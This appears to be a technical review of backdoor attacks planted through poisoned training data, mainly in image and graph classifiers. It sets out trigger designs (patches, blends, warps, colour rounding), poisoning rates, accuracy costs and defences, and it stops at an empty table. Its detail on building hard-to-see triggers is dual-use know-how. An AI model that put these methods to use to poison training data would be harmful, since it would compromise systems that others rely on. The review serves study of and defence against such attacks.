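# Backdoors Planted by Poisoned Training Data: Their Cost to Normal Accuracy, Their Effect on Model Weights, and How Visible Their Triggers Are

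## How poisoned data plants a backdoor

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. For example, a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary stop signs correctly but mistake one with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed limit sign. Attackers can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to a training set so that a model trained on it learns the hidden behaviour. This is the most common method in the attack literature, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). Attackers can also tamper directly with a model's weights or architecture, as Childress, Collyer and Knapp describe in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025).

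Most early work concerned image classifiers. By 2020, the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, by Gao, Doan and colleagues, also listed attacks on models for text, audio, source code and wireless signals.

People often say that planting a backdoor with poisoned data requires adversarial training, that this training makes the model somewhat less accurate at its intended task, and that anyone who looks through the data can see the trigger. Judging these claims requires both experiments and clear definitions of the terms, and both depend on how a model learns from examples.

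### Training on a mixed data set

A classifier is a function $F_\theta$ that takes an input $x$, such as an image, and returns a probability for each possible label. The symbol $\theta$ stands for its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which there may be millions. The training set holds $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$. A loss function $\ell$ gives a large value when the model assigns the listed label a low probability. Training is a search for the weights that make the average loss small:

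$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The training program takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, and moves it slightly. It repeats this many thousands of times. It doesn't check where an example came from or whether its label is true.

Now suppose an attacker adds $m$ poisoned samples to $n$ clean ones. Write $T(x)$ for an image with the trigger added and $t$ for the label that the attacker wants. The objective becomes:

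$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n+m}\left[\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(F_\theta(T(x_j)),\, t\big)\right]$$

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same objective more compactly, as one loss over the union of a clean set and a backdoor set. When the loss is split into two sums, the first trains the model to do its normal task, and the second trains it to output $t$ whenever the trigger is present.

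If poisoned samples make up one per cent of the training set, the second sum gets one per cent of the weight in the average. This small share can still affect what the model learns, because a model that ignores the trigger gets nearly all of those samples wrong, and the loss is large on wrong answers. The poisoned images may have little in common except the patch and the label, so the model can easily reduce the loss by responding to the patch. *BadPatches* (2025) describes the result as a shortcut between trigger and label, which the model learns under standard training procedures while it learns the ordinary task from the clean samples.

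The second sum doesn't have to interfere with the first. If no clean input carries the trigger, the two sums concern different inputs, and one function can satisfy both. This assumes that the model has enough capacity for both, an assumption that *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) identifies as implicit in the original attack. If the model is too small, or the trigger resembles something in ordinary images, improving one sum starts to worsen the other.

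### The BadNets experiments

The standard reference on these attacks is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) credits it as the first work to discuss targeted backdoors in machine-learning models. Gao and colleagues trace neural-network backdoors to 2013 but date the surge of attacks to 2017.

Gu and colleagues imagined a user who pays an outside company to train a network. The user chooses the architecture, gets back the trained weights, and tests them on images the company has never seen. If accuracy falls below a target, the user rejects the model. A malicious trainer therefore has to keep accuracy on normal images high, and cannot add a second network to detect the trigger, because the user would notice the changed architecture. Gu and colleagues asked whether ordinary training could produce weights that let the user's chosen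 network both classify normal images accurately and detect the trigger.

The researchers started with MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a standard network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. They copied randomly chosen training images and lit up a single pixel, or in a second version a small pattern of pixels, in the bottom right corner of each copy. They changed the labels on the copies, added the copies to the original training set, and retrained the network. They had already checked that this corner is always dark in the original images, so that no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

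Then they measured how often the network misclassified clean test digits and how often it failed to give the attacker's label to digits with the trigger. They ran the single-pixel attack 90 times, once for every way of turning one digit into another. The error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honest network, and in some runs it was 0.05 points below. The error on digits with the trigger never exceeded 0.09%.

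A harder variant of the attack raised the label of every triggered digit by one, so the network still had to recognise the digit to give the label the attacker wanted. Its error on clean digits averaged 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network trained without poisoned data, and it failed to give the attacker's label on 0.56% of triggered digits.

In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size or batch size before training would converge, which is possible for a malicious trainer but not for someone who only supplies data. Raising the share of poisoned images reduced errors on triggered digits but increased errors on clean ones, so even the first experiments showed a trade-off between the strength of the backdoor and normal accuracy. The attack still worked when only 10% of the images in the training set were poisoned.

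The second test used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs and a detector that sorted signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, about the size of a Post-it note and near the bottom of the sign. Gu and colleagues relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs and trained one model for each trigger.

| Model | Accuracy on all clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
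|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues call the backdoored models' average accuracy comparable to that of the honest model. That is fair for the square and flower triggers but slightly generous for the bomb, which lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the class whose label the attacker gave to the poisoned images, fell in all three models, by as much as 12 points. With one figure per model and no spread over repeated runs, we can't tell how much of these drops is due to poisoning and how much to chance, but an average can clearly hide damage to a single class.

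In a further variant, where triggered signs received random wrong labels, clean accuracy dropped to 86.4% and accuracy on triggered signs to 1.3%.

They also tried it outdoors. They stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model called it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. (They took the note off afterwards.)

### What an attacker who only supplies data controls

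In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied how much an attacker could do with less power than a company that runs the whole training process. Such an attacker could be an insider on a data-collection team who can add a few pictures to a face-recognition data set. The attacker does not know the model's architecture and cannot see the rest of the training data.

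The attacker chooses the appearance and number of the added pictures, and also their labels if nobody checks them. The victim controls everything else, including the architecture, loss function, step size and length of training.

Chen and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned samples in a training set of around 600,000 images, or about one in 12,000, to make a pattern work as a trigger with a success rate above 90%. Five samples were enough for a narrower attack, in which the backdoor worked only for inputs resembling one chosen image. A physical object could also be a trigger. In one case, a pair of reading glasses led the system to recognise different wearers as the person the attacker had picked.

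Planting a backdoor does not always need a special kind of training. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that when the attacker only supplies data, the victim minimises the same loss function as for an honest classifier. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) makes the same assumption for models that process program code. Attackers also have realistic opportunities to supply data. Gao and colleagues point to data sets that volunteers contribute to or that developers collect from the web. Their example is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on web pages that Reddit users had interacted with.

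An attacker who controls training can retune the procedure until both normal accuracy and the backdoor's success rate look good, but one who only supplies fifty pictures can't. A small loss of accuracy in the first case therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss in the second.

### The numbers that researchers report

Clean accuracy, which some papers call benign accuracy, is the share of test inputs without the trigger that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the model gives the attacker's label. According to Gao and colleagues, a successful backdoor should keep clean accuracy close to that of a clean model and have a high attack success rate.

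The accuracy lost to a backdoor is the difference between the backdoored model and a clean model trained on the same task. A backdoored model with 87% accuracy on clean inputs has lost nothing if training on clean data also gives 87%. Two training runs can differ slightly for reasons unrelated to poison. This probably explains the digit networks that did marginally better after poisoning, so their results don't show that poisoning improves accuracy.

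The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that is poisoned, but papers calculate it differently. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) divides the number of poisoned samples by the number of benign ones, whereas *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks* divides by the whole set. For 100 poisoned images and 1,000 clean ones, the first method gives 10% and the second gives 9.1%. The difference hardly matters at low rates, and the TrojAI report mentions successful attacks at only 0.005%.

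In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to a sample and replaces its correct label $y$ with a wrong label $t$, as in every experiment described so far on digits and traffic signs. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger but keeps $y$, so a picture of a dog with the trigger on it is still labelled "dog". Clean-label poison is harder to catch by eye because the picture and label agree. It is also harder to make work, because the model can often classify those samples correctly from the dog and is therefore less likely to learn to rely on the trigger.

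### Poisoning that is meant to ruin a model

Availability poisoning (also called untargeted or indiscriminate poisoning) aims only to make a model worse. Some of the belief that backdoor poisoning lowers accuracy comes from confusing the two. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes availability poisoning from backdoor attacks, where the attacker tries to preserve accuracy on clean inputs, and from targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants errors on particular inputs and needs no trigger.

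Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on collaborative learning in which poisoning 10% of the data caused a model to misclassify one class with a 99% success rate. Anyone who tested that model on held-out images would see the failure. The same test on a backdoored model gives normal scores because held-out images do not contain the trigger. Attackers have every incentive to keep any loss of accuracy small, since it could expose the attack, but they do not necessarily succeed.

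### Two meanings of "adversarial training"

People who say that a backdoor requires adversarial training usually mean that the model must train on an adversary's data. In that sense, the claim is true of data-poisoning backdoors almost by definition.

Researchers normally use the term for something else. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by searching for the change that makes a particular model err. Adversarial training is a defence against such inputs. In its usual form the objective is:

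$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(F_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

For each training example, an inner search looks for the small change $\delta$, no larger than a limit $\epsilon$, that most increases the current model's loss. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct label despite this change. This kind of training takes a lot of compute because the search starts again as the weights change.

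The poisoned objective doesn't include a search for a perturbation, so the attacker can pick a trigger, such as a yellow square, before any model exists. The same square then works on many different images, whereas an adversarial example depends on the model it was made to fool and usually on the specific input as well. Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to small changes in general, while poisoned training makes it highly sensitive to one particular change.

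One method in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* uses adversarial perturbations to prepare the poisoned images, so that correctly labelled samples plant the backdoor more effectively. The attacker perturbs the images before the victim's training begins, and the victim can train in the ordinary way. Poisoning backdoors therefore do not require adversarial training in the technical sense.

### The claims to test

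Two parts of the common description still need testing, the loss of accuracy and the visible trigger. A claim about the model's weights also needs testing, because someone who receives a finished model may have no training data to inspect.

The accuracy claim is that a model trained on poisoned data does worse on clean inputs than the same architecture trained on clean data for the same task. *BadNets* alone reports results ranging from a slight improvement to a loss of 3.6 points, so the claim is unlikely to have a yes-or-no answer, and it is more useful to ask which conditions make the loss large.

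The claim that a backdoor leaves a mark in a model's weights is informative only if the mark is recognisable, meaning that an inspector who has the weights but doesn't know the trigger could tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Xu and colleagues observe that every backdoor attack ultimately alters the model's parameters, but so does every additional training image.

A person looking through the training data could in principle spot the early triggers, which were square patches. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) notes that people can see these patches and find them by inspection. Someone who misses the sticker on a stop sign may still notice that the sign is labelled as a speed limit. But attackers have also designed much fainter triggers, and if only fifty of 600,000 pictures are poisoned, an inspector would have to look at one of those fifty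 to have a chance of noticing the attack.

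## Experiments that measure the loss of accuracy

The traffic-sign results in *BadNets* showed that the accuracy lost to a backdoor can depend on the trigger, but they came from one small data set. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) made a much wider comparison of ten published attacks under a common protocol. They mainly studied the traces each backdoor leaves, but also reported their models' clean accuracy.

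### Ten attacks on four data sets

Tajalli and colleagues used four standard collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each hold 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 pixels square, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, and Imagenette has ten classes of slightly larger pictures. The main network was ResNet18, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. They repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison on VGG16, another convolutional network, and on ViT-Small, a transformer. Every model started from random weights and went through its training set 200 times.

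One of the ten attacks edits a finished model and needs no training data. The other nine poison the training set, and in four of them the attacker also controls the training process. BadNets stamps a patch on the image, Blend mixes in a second picture, WaNet warps the image slightly, BppAttack coarsens its colour values, and DFST applies a style filter. Narcissus and Grond are clean-label attacks that optimise their triggers. Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend give the attacker's label to only some of the triggered images, as Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) explain in *Pick your Poison*.

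The usual poisoning rates were 5% and 0.3%. Narcissus and Grond are clean-label attacks, which can only alter images that already belong to the target class. That class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of Tiny-ImageNet, so the higher rate for these two attacks was 0.7% on CIFAR-100 and 0.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. The table shows ResNet18's percentage accuracy on clean test images at the higher rate, unless otherwise noted.

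| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.7 | 73.3 | 59.2 | 87.7 |
| BadNets | 94.5 | 72.9 | 58.4 | 88.3 |
| Blend | 94.3 | 72.4 | 58.2 | 88.6 |
| BppAttack | 94.4 | 73.0 | 59.4 | 88.9 |
| DFST | 95.0 | 73.6 | 59.2 | 88.7 |
| Narcissus | 94.4 | 73.0 | 59.0 | 87.8 |
| Grond | 94.7 | 74.7 | 59.0 | 87.0 |
| Adap-Patch | 93.9 | 70.9 | 57.0 | 87.6 |
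| Adap-Blend | 94.0 | 71.8 | 57.6 | 87.6 |
| WaNet | 93.4 | 66.8 | 57.9 | 86.6 |
| WaNet, lower rate (2% on CIFAR-10, 0.3% elsewhere) | 93.5 | 66.6 | 58.6 | 79.1 |

Six of the nine attacks reduce accuracy by less than one percentage point on every data set. Of these, BadNets, Blend and DFST had success rates of about 99% or more at the same settings, so failed backdoors don't explain their small losses. The two adaptive attacks reduce accuracy by up to 2.4 points. WaNet reduces it by 6.5 points on CIFAR-100 and by 8.6 points on Imagenette at the *lower* poisoning rate.

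Results were similar on the other architectures. On VGG16, BadNets left accuracy at 93.5%, the same as the clean model's, while WaNet reduced it to 88.9%. On ViT-Small, WaNet reduced accuracy by 1.6 points, and its trigger worked only 22% of the time.

### How large a gap chance can produce

A test set is only a sample of the images a model might meet, so a measured accuracy has some sampling error. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ test images, the standard error is:

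$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.947$ and $n = 10{,}000$ this comes to 0.22 percentage points. A comparison involves two models, each with its own error, and if we treat the two errors as independent, the standard error of the gap is:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A gap of more than about two standard errors is hard to attribute to the choice of test images. The formula gives the following results for the accuracies above.

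| Comparison with the clean model | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 1.3 | 0.33 | 3.9 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 6.5 | 0.65 | 10 |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4.6 | 0.40 | 11 |

Chance could easily explain the BadNets gap but not the WaNet gaps. Treating the two models' errors as independent slightly overstates the noise, because both models were tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Even so, a gap of 0.2 points is only 20 images. If only one of the two models was right on, say, 400 images, chance could easily split those images 210 to 190.

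This calculation takes the two trained models as given, but training is also random because it depends on the starting weights and the order of the images. Tajalli and colleagues trained each model in their main comparison only once. To check how much results vary between runs, they retrained four attacks on CIFAR-10 with four more random seeds. For BadNets, Blend and BppAttack, both clean accuracy and attack success varied by less than half a percentage point. WaNet's attack success ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and they don't report the spread of its clean accuracy.

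The 1.3-point loss for WaNet on CIFAR-10 is probably real but could be smaller or larger with another seed. The losses on CIFAR-100 and with VGG16 are too large to be explained by half a point of variation. The Imagenette result of 79.1% is the most doubtful, because it comes from a single run of an unstable attack and the backdoor worked only 61% of the time.

Variation between random seeds also makes apparent gains in accuracy hard to interpret. On CIFAR-100, the model backdoored with Grond scored 1.4 points higher than the clean model, a difference of more than two standard errors. Grond's attacker controls the training, and the changed procedure may have helped, or the clean run may have scored slightly low by chance. Either way, a loss of about a point on this data set is weak evidence of damage when it comes from one pair of runs.

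### Wrong labels

Poisoned training could lower accuracy in several ways. Most obviously, a dirty-label attack puts false labels into the data, and a network trained on pictures of horses labelled "aeroplane" might start to confuse the two.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026) came close to isolating this effect in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They trained simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothes (Fashion-MNIST). In one condition, they gave 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images a random wrong label and changed nothing else. In the other, they stamped a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of the same share of images and labeled them all as class 0. The classifiers were logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which both separate the classes with flat boundaries, and a random forest, which takes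 a vote among 100 decision trees.

| Classifier and data, 20% altered | Clean accuracy | Points lost to wrong labels alone | Points lost to wrong labels with the square | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 90.1% | 7.1 | 0.3 | 98.8% |
| Linear SVM, digits | 84.0% | 5.0 | 1.2 | 99.6% |
| Random forest, digits | 94.8% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Logistic regression, clothes | 83.0% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 98.7% |
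| Linear SVM, clothes | 76.7% | 6.0 | 3.3 | 99.4% |
| Random forest, clothes | 84.6% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100% |

Across all 18 combinations of data set, classifier and rate, wrong labels alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, while wrong labels with the square lowered it by 0.5. With the square, the classifier can account for the false labels by learning that a white corner means class 0, without changing how it recognizes a shoe. The comparison isn't perfect, because random wrong labels and a single fixed wrong label could lower accuracy by different amounts even without a trigger.

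The largest backdoor loss was 3.3 points, for the linear SVM on clothes, but this experiment alone doesn't establish that the loss is real. The test set had only 2,000 images, so the standard error of that gap is about 1.4 points. It is also the largest of 18 gaps, all from one random seed. A real loss is still quite plausible, because a linear model has little ability to treat the corner separately from the rest of the picture.

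If the trigger is hard for a network to learn, the wrong labels should behave more like ordinary label noise. The adaptive attacks of Tajalli and colleagues are consistent with this. Some of their triggered images keep the correct label, so the trigger predicts the target class less reliably. At a 5% poisoning rate, Adap-Patch lowered normal accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 2.4 points and had a success rate of 67%, while BadNets lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and had a success rate of 100%. At a 0.3% poisoning rate, Adap-Patch lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

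### Fewer clean images

Poisoned samples can also replace clean ones, leaving the model with fewer clean samples to learn from. Gu and colleagues avoided this in their digit experiments by adding poisoned copies to an intact training set. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines poisoning as altering images already in the training set, as most benchmarks do.

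Poisoning 5% of a training set of 50,000 images leaves 47,500 clean ones. The average class drops from 5,000 clean images to 4,750 in CIFAR-10, and from 500 to 475 in CIFAR-100. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the attacker alters 150 images and leaves 49,850 clean.

Poisoning 5% of the training set removes 2,500 clean images. Suppose, for illustration, that a network's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images. Losing 5% of them would multiply the error by $1/\sqrt{0.95}$, or about 1.026. ResNet18's error would rise from 5.3% to 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.7% to 27.4% on CIFAR-100. BadNets lowered accuracy by 0.2 and 0.4 points on these sets, so the loss of clean images could account for most or all of the drop. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the same rule predicts a loss of under 0.05 points on CIFAR-100, where the BadNets model scored 73.5%, slightly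 above the clean model.

### Why WaNet loses more

Displacement can't explain WaNet's loss on CIFAR-100. At a 5% poisoning rate, BadNets displaced as many images and added as many false labels, but it lost 0.4 points of accuracy while WaNet lost 6.5. At the lower rate, WaNet poisoned about 150 of the 50,000 images and still lost 6.7 points, which is 670 more mistakes on the test set. 150 false labels seem unlikely to cause that many mistakes, even if the network learned nothing from the trigger.

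The remaining explanations are specific to the attack. WaNet can include extra "noise" samples, images that receive a trigger but keep their correct labels. In the version Zhu and colleagues describe, these make up a further 20% of the training set. At a poisoning rate of 5% on 50,000 images, that would mean 2,500 poisoned images, 10,000 noise samples and 37,500 untouched images. The model still learns the correct classes from the noise samples, but it learns them from warped images.

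Tajalli and colleagues took their WaNet code from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences, and don't report whether they used noise samples. Even if they did, noise samples alone may not explain their result. Zhu and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, with 10% of the data poisoned and no defence, and their WaNet model scored 74.3%, higher than their BadNets model at 73.1%. If that run included noise samples, as their description of the attack suggests, then noise samples need not reduce accuracy much on this data set.

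Another possible reason is that the trigger resembles something in normal images. A good classifier ignores small distortions of shape, but WaNet trains the network to ignore most of them and react strongly to one. These experiments did not measure whether this is the reason.

Zhu and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who knew about it. They adjusted each trigger so that a network's internal representation of the triggered image stayed close to that of the clean one. The network they trained in the process reached 75.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.2% for the same architecture trained on clean data. The attack ran for only ten passes through the data, while ordinary training ran for 200, so unfinished training may explain much of the gap. A model trained with their defence on the same kind of poisoned data reached 90.0%.

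WaNet's large loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 is therefore specific to the attack as Tajalli and colleagues trained it, and its cause is still unknown. A faint trigger alone doesn't explain the loss, because BppAttack changed the images even less than WaNet by most of their measures and lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points on any of the four data sets at a 5% poisoning rate.

### Raising the poisoning rate

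Tajalli and colleagues tested nine poisoning attacks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Raising the poisoning rate from 0.3% to 5% slightly lowered accuracy on both datasets for BadNets, Blend and the two adaptive attacks, while the other five showed no consistent drop. With Blend, for example, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 73.6% to 72.4%. Zhu and colleagues tested ten attacks at a 10% poisoning rate on a small network for CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 89.8%, 1.4 points below the 91.2% the network reached when trained on clean data.

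They also poisoned ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. Here they took transformers already trained on clean data and trained them further on data with BadNets patches.

| Model | Accuracy at 1% poisoning | Accuracy at 10% | Attack success at 1% | Attack success at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 (smallest) | 71.2% | 71.1% | 0.2% | 97.9% |
| ViT-S/16 | 79.1% | 79.0% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
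| ViT-B/16 (largest) | 81.9% | 81.6% | 97.0% | 97.3% |

In the two smaller models, ten times as much poisoned data made a failed backdoor work, and accuracy fell by about 0.1 points. With 50,000 test images, all three drops are within sampling error. A model that already performs the normal task well may lose less accuracy than one that learns the task and the backdoor together.

Evidence from still higher rates is harder to use because Zhu and colleagues, who went up to 50%, tested only with their defence switched on. The defence adds a small side branch to the network, steers the backdoor into that branch during training and then removes it. Accuracy held up for most attacks, but it dropped for WaNet above a rate of 30% and for Dynamic, whose trigger varies from image to image, above 40%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drops to the noise samples. At a 50% rate, WaNet leaves only 30% of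 the images untouched.

The defence also affects accuracy, which makes the poison's own effect harder to isolate. BadNets and Blend models were somewhat less accurate at 1% poisoning than at higher rates, because the side branch had little backdoor to learn and also learned some of the normal task. On CIFAR-100, however, the defence raised accuracy for BadNets from 73.1% to 75.5%. The backdoor might have been interfering with normal learning, but accuracy fell slightly for three of the other four attacks, so it is hard to generalise.

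Lukas and Kerschbaum found that poisoning more samples also makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. Their abstract mentions an accuracy decline of up to 2%, but this comes from their defences, not the poisoning.

### Backdoors in graph networks

A graph neural network classifies items using the connections between them, such as citations between papers. In a clean-label backdoor on such a network, the attacker attaches a few extra nodes as a trigger to items that already belong to the target class. In *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026) proposed a new attack of this kind, BA-Logic, and compared it with six other attacks, averaging each result over five runs.

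On Cora, a small standard graph, one type of network had 83.8% accuracy without poison. BA-Logic reduced this to 83.6% and succeeded 98.5% of the time. The other six attacks reduced accuracy to between 74.2% and 80.8%, and their success rates ranged from 18% to 68%. EBA-C reduced accuracy the most, by nearly ten points. It caused about the same loss on two other types of network, so the loss was not due to one unusual model.

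In this experiment, the attacks that damaged accuracy most were also bad at planting backdoors. A large loss of accuracy can be a sign of a clumsy attack, and it does not necessarily help the attacker. To avoid such a loss, Zhang and colleagues designed BA-Logic to make the trigger matter more to the network's decision than the item's real neighbours, but only by a set margin, because making the trigger as important as possible would seriously damage the model.

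Cora seems unusually sensitive, though. On Pubmed, a second graph, no attack lowered this type of network's accuracy by more than about a point. Raising the number of poisoned nodes there from 100 to 300 changed accuracy by between +0.1 and −0.6 points and barely improved the success of the four attacks tested this way. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the winning attack, and several of the rival attacks were designed for dirty labels.

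### The resistance point and what it costs to raise it

The poisoning rate at which a backdoor starts to work depends on how the victim trains the model. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) define a pipeline's resistance point as the lowest poisoning percentage at which the backdoor's accuracy rises rapidly. An engineer can measure this point before any attack. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with ImageNet transformers, the resistance point for that trigger would lie between 1% and 10% for the smaller models and below 1% for the largest.

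An engineer doesn't know which trigger an attacker will choose, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use one that is deliberately easy to learn and covers 5–10% of the input. They reason that a realistic backdoor would have a smaller trigger, be harder to learn and so need more poisoned samples. Someone able to cover as much of an image as this trigger does at test time could fool an ordinary model with an adversarial patch, without poisoning anything. The argument works well for patches, but it is less clear that it covers triggers such as Blend, which spread a weak change over the whole picture.

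Mithridates then searches through training settings, such as the step size, for combinations that score well on both normal accuracy and resistance. Engineers already run such searches to improve accuracy, so this doesn't require a new training method. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that the resistance point rises by a factor of three to five while accuracy falls slightly, and that the new settings also help against actual backdoor attacks. If a pipeline with 50,000 training images had a resistance point of 0.1%, a threefold rise would mean the attacker needed 150 poisoned images instead of 50.

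A defender can gain resistance with little loss of accuracy because the settings that matter most for accuracy are different from those that matter most for resistance. The defender chooses to accept this loss, which occurs even if no one attacks.

### What average accuracy hides

The losses on speed-limit signs in *BadNets* show that an average can hide damage to one class. In CIFAR-10, each class makes up a tenth of the test images, so a two-point loss in one class lowers the average by 0.2 points, the same size as the *BadNets* gap that looked like noise.

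Clean-label attacks make the problem worse, because all their poison goes into one class. A poisoning rate of 0.7% on CIFAR-100 is 350 of the 500 images in the target class, and a rate of 0.4% on Tiny-ImageNet is four fifths of that class. Narcissus lowered average accuracy by just 0.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 points on Tiny-ImageNet, but the average would hardly change even if the model failed on every image of the target class. If the model did as well as before on the other classes, its average would fall by at most 1 point on CIFAR-100 and half a point on Tiny-ImageNet.

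Tajalli and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their results can't settle whether any single class suffered in this way.

Zhu and colleagues compare the per-class CIFAR-10 accuracy of a model trained on clean data with that of a defended model trained on poisoned data. Average accuracy falls by 1.1 points, from 91.1% to 90.0%. Accuracy on class 0, the attacker's target, falls from 90.8% to 84.4%, which accounts for about 60% of the total loss. Each class has 1,000 test images, so this 6.4-point drop is more than four standard errors.

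This looks a lot like the speed-limit result, but the defence could have caused it. The defence pushes the main network away from whatever the side branch has learned, which is mostly to answer "class 0". Zhu and colleagues don't report the undefended model's accuracy on each class, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

They also measured accuracy on nine rare classes in a German traffic-sign data set, where the average fell only from 89.0% to 88.5%. Accuracy rose 10 points in one class and fell 7 and 5 points in two others. Rare signs have few test images, so a handful of mistakes can cause changes this large.

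## Making the trigger and the wrong label harder to see

Someone inspecting a poisoned training set might notice a strange pattern in the images or a label that doesn't fit its picture. Attackers have found ways to hide both, though these methods usually have drawbacks.

### Patches, blends, warps and rounded colours

The fixed patches in *BadNets* replace the same few pixels in every poisoned image, which makes them easy for a person to spot.

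A trigger can be visible without looking suspicious, though. Chen and colleagues used reading glasses, which people often wear in photographs. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, call such triggers semantic. They note that physical objects can work well as triggers, but how well they work depends on placement, viewpoint and image quality.

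Blending spreads the trigger thinly over the whole picture. If $k$ is the trigger picture and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1, the poisoned image is:

$$T(x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,k$$

Chen and colleagues wanted a pattern that people would hardly notice, partly so that nobody would remove the poisoned samples and partly so that no other attacker could discover the trigger and use it. Xu and colleagues describe a common version in which the pattern $k$ is a picture of Hello Kitty. No colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by more than $\alpha$.

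Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, argued that patches and blends both add foreign content to a picture, which people are good at spotting. People are much worse at noticing small changes of shape. Their trigger therefore adds nothing and only moves what is already there:

$$T(x)[p] = x\big[p + M(p)\big]$$

The pixel at position $p$ takes its colour from a nearby point, and the warping field $M$ gives the direction and distance to that point. The shifts are small and vary smoothly across the image, and $M$ is the same for every image.

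BppAttack rounds colours to a coarser palette. If $\Delta$ is the step between neighbouring shades, then:

$$T(x) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{\Delta}\right)$$

No colour value moves by more than $\Delta/2$. What the network learns to recognise is the absence of the shades in between.

### Measuring the change to an image

Researchers use several standard measures to compare an image before and after someone adds the trigger. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared changes to all colour values. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts this on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

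$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means a fainter trigger, and a gain of 10 decibels means the squared error is ten times smaller. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows across the two images, and equals 1 if they are identical. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) measures how far apart the two images' internal representations are in a network trained on photographs, and equals 0 if the images are identical.

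Tajalli and colleagues applied these measures to their ten attacks. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, with two values from their other data sets.

| Trigger | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Sum of all changes | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
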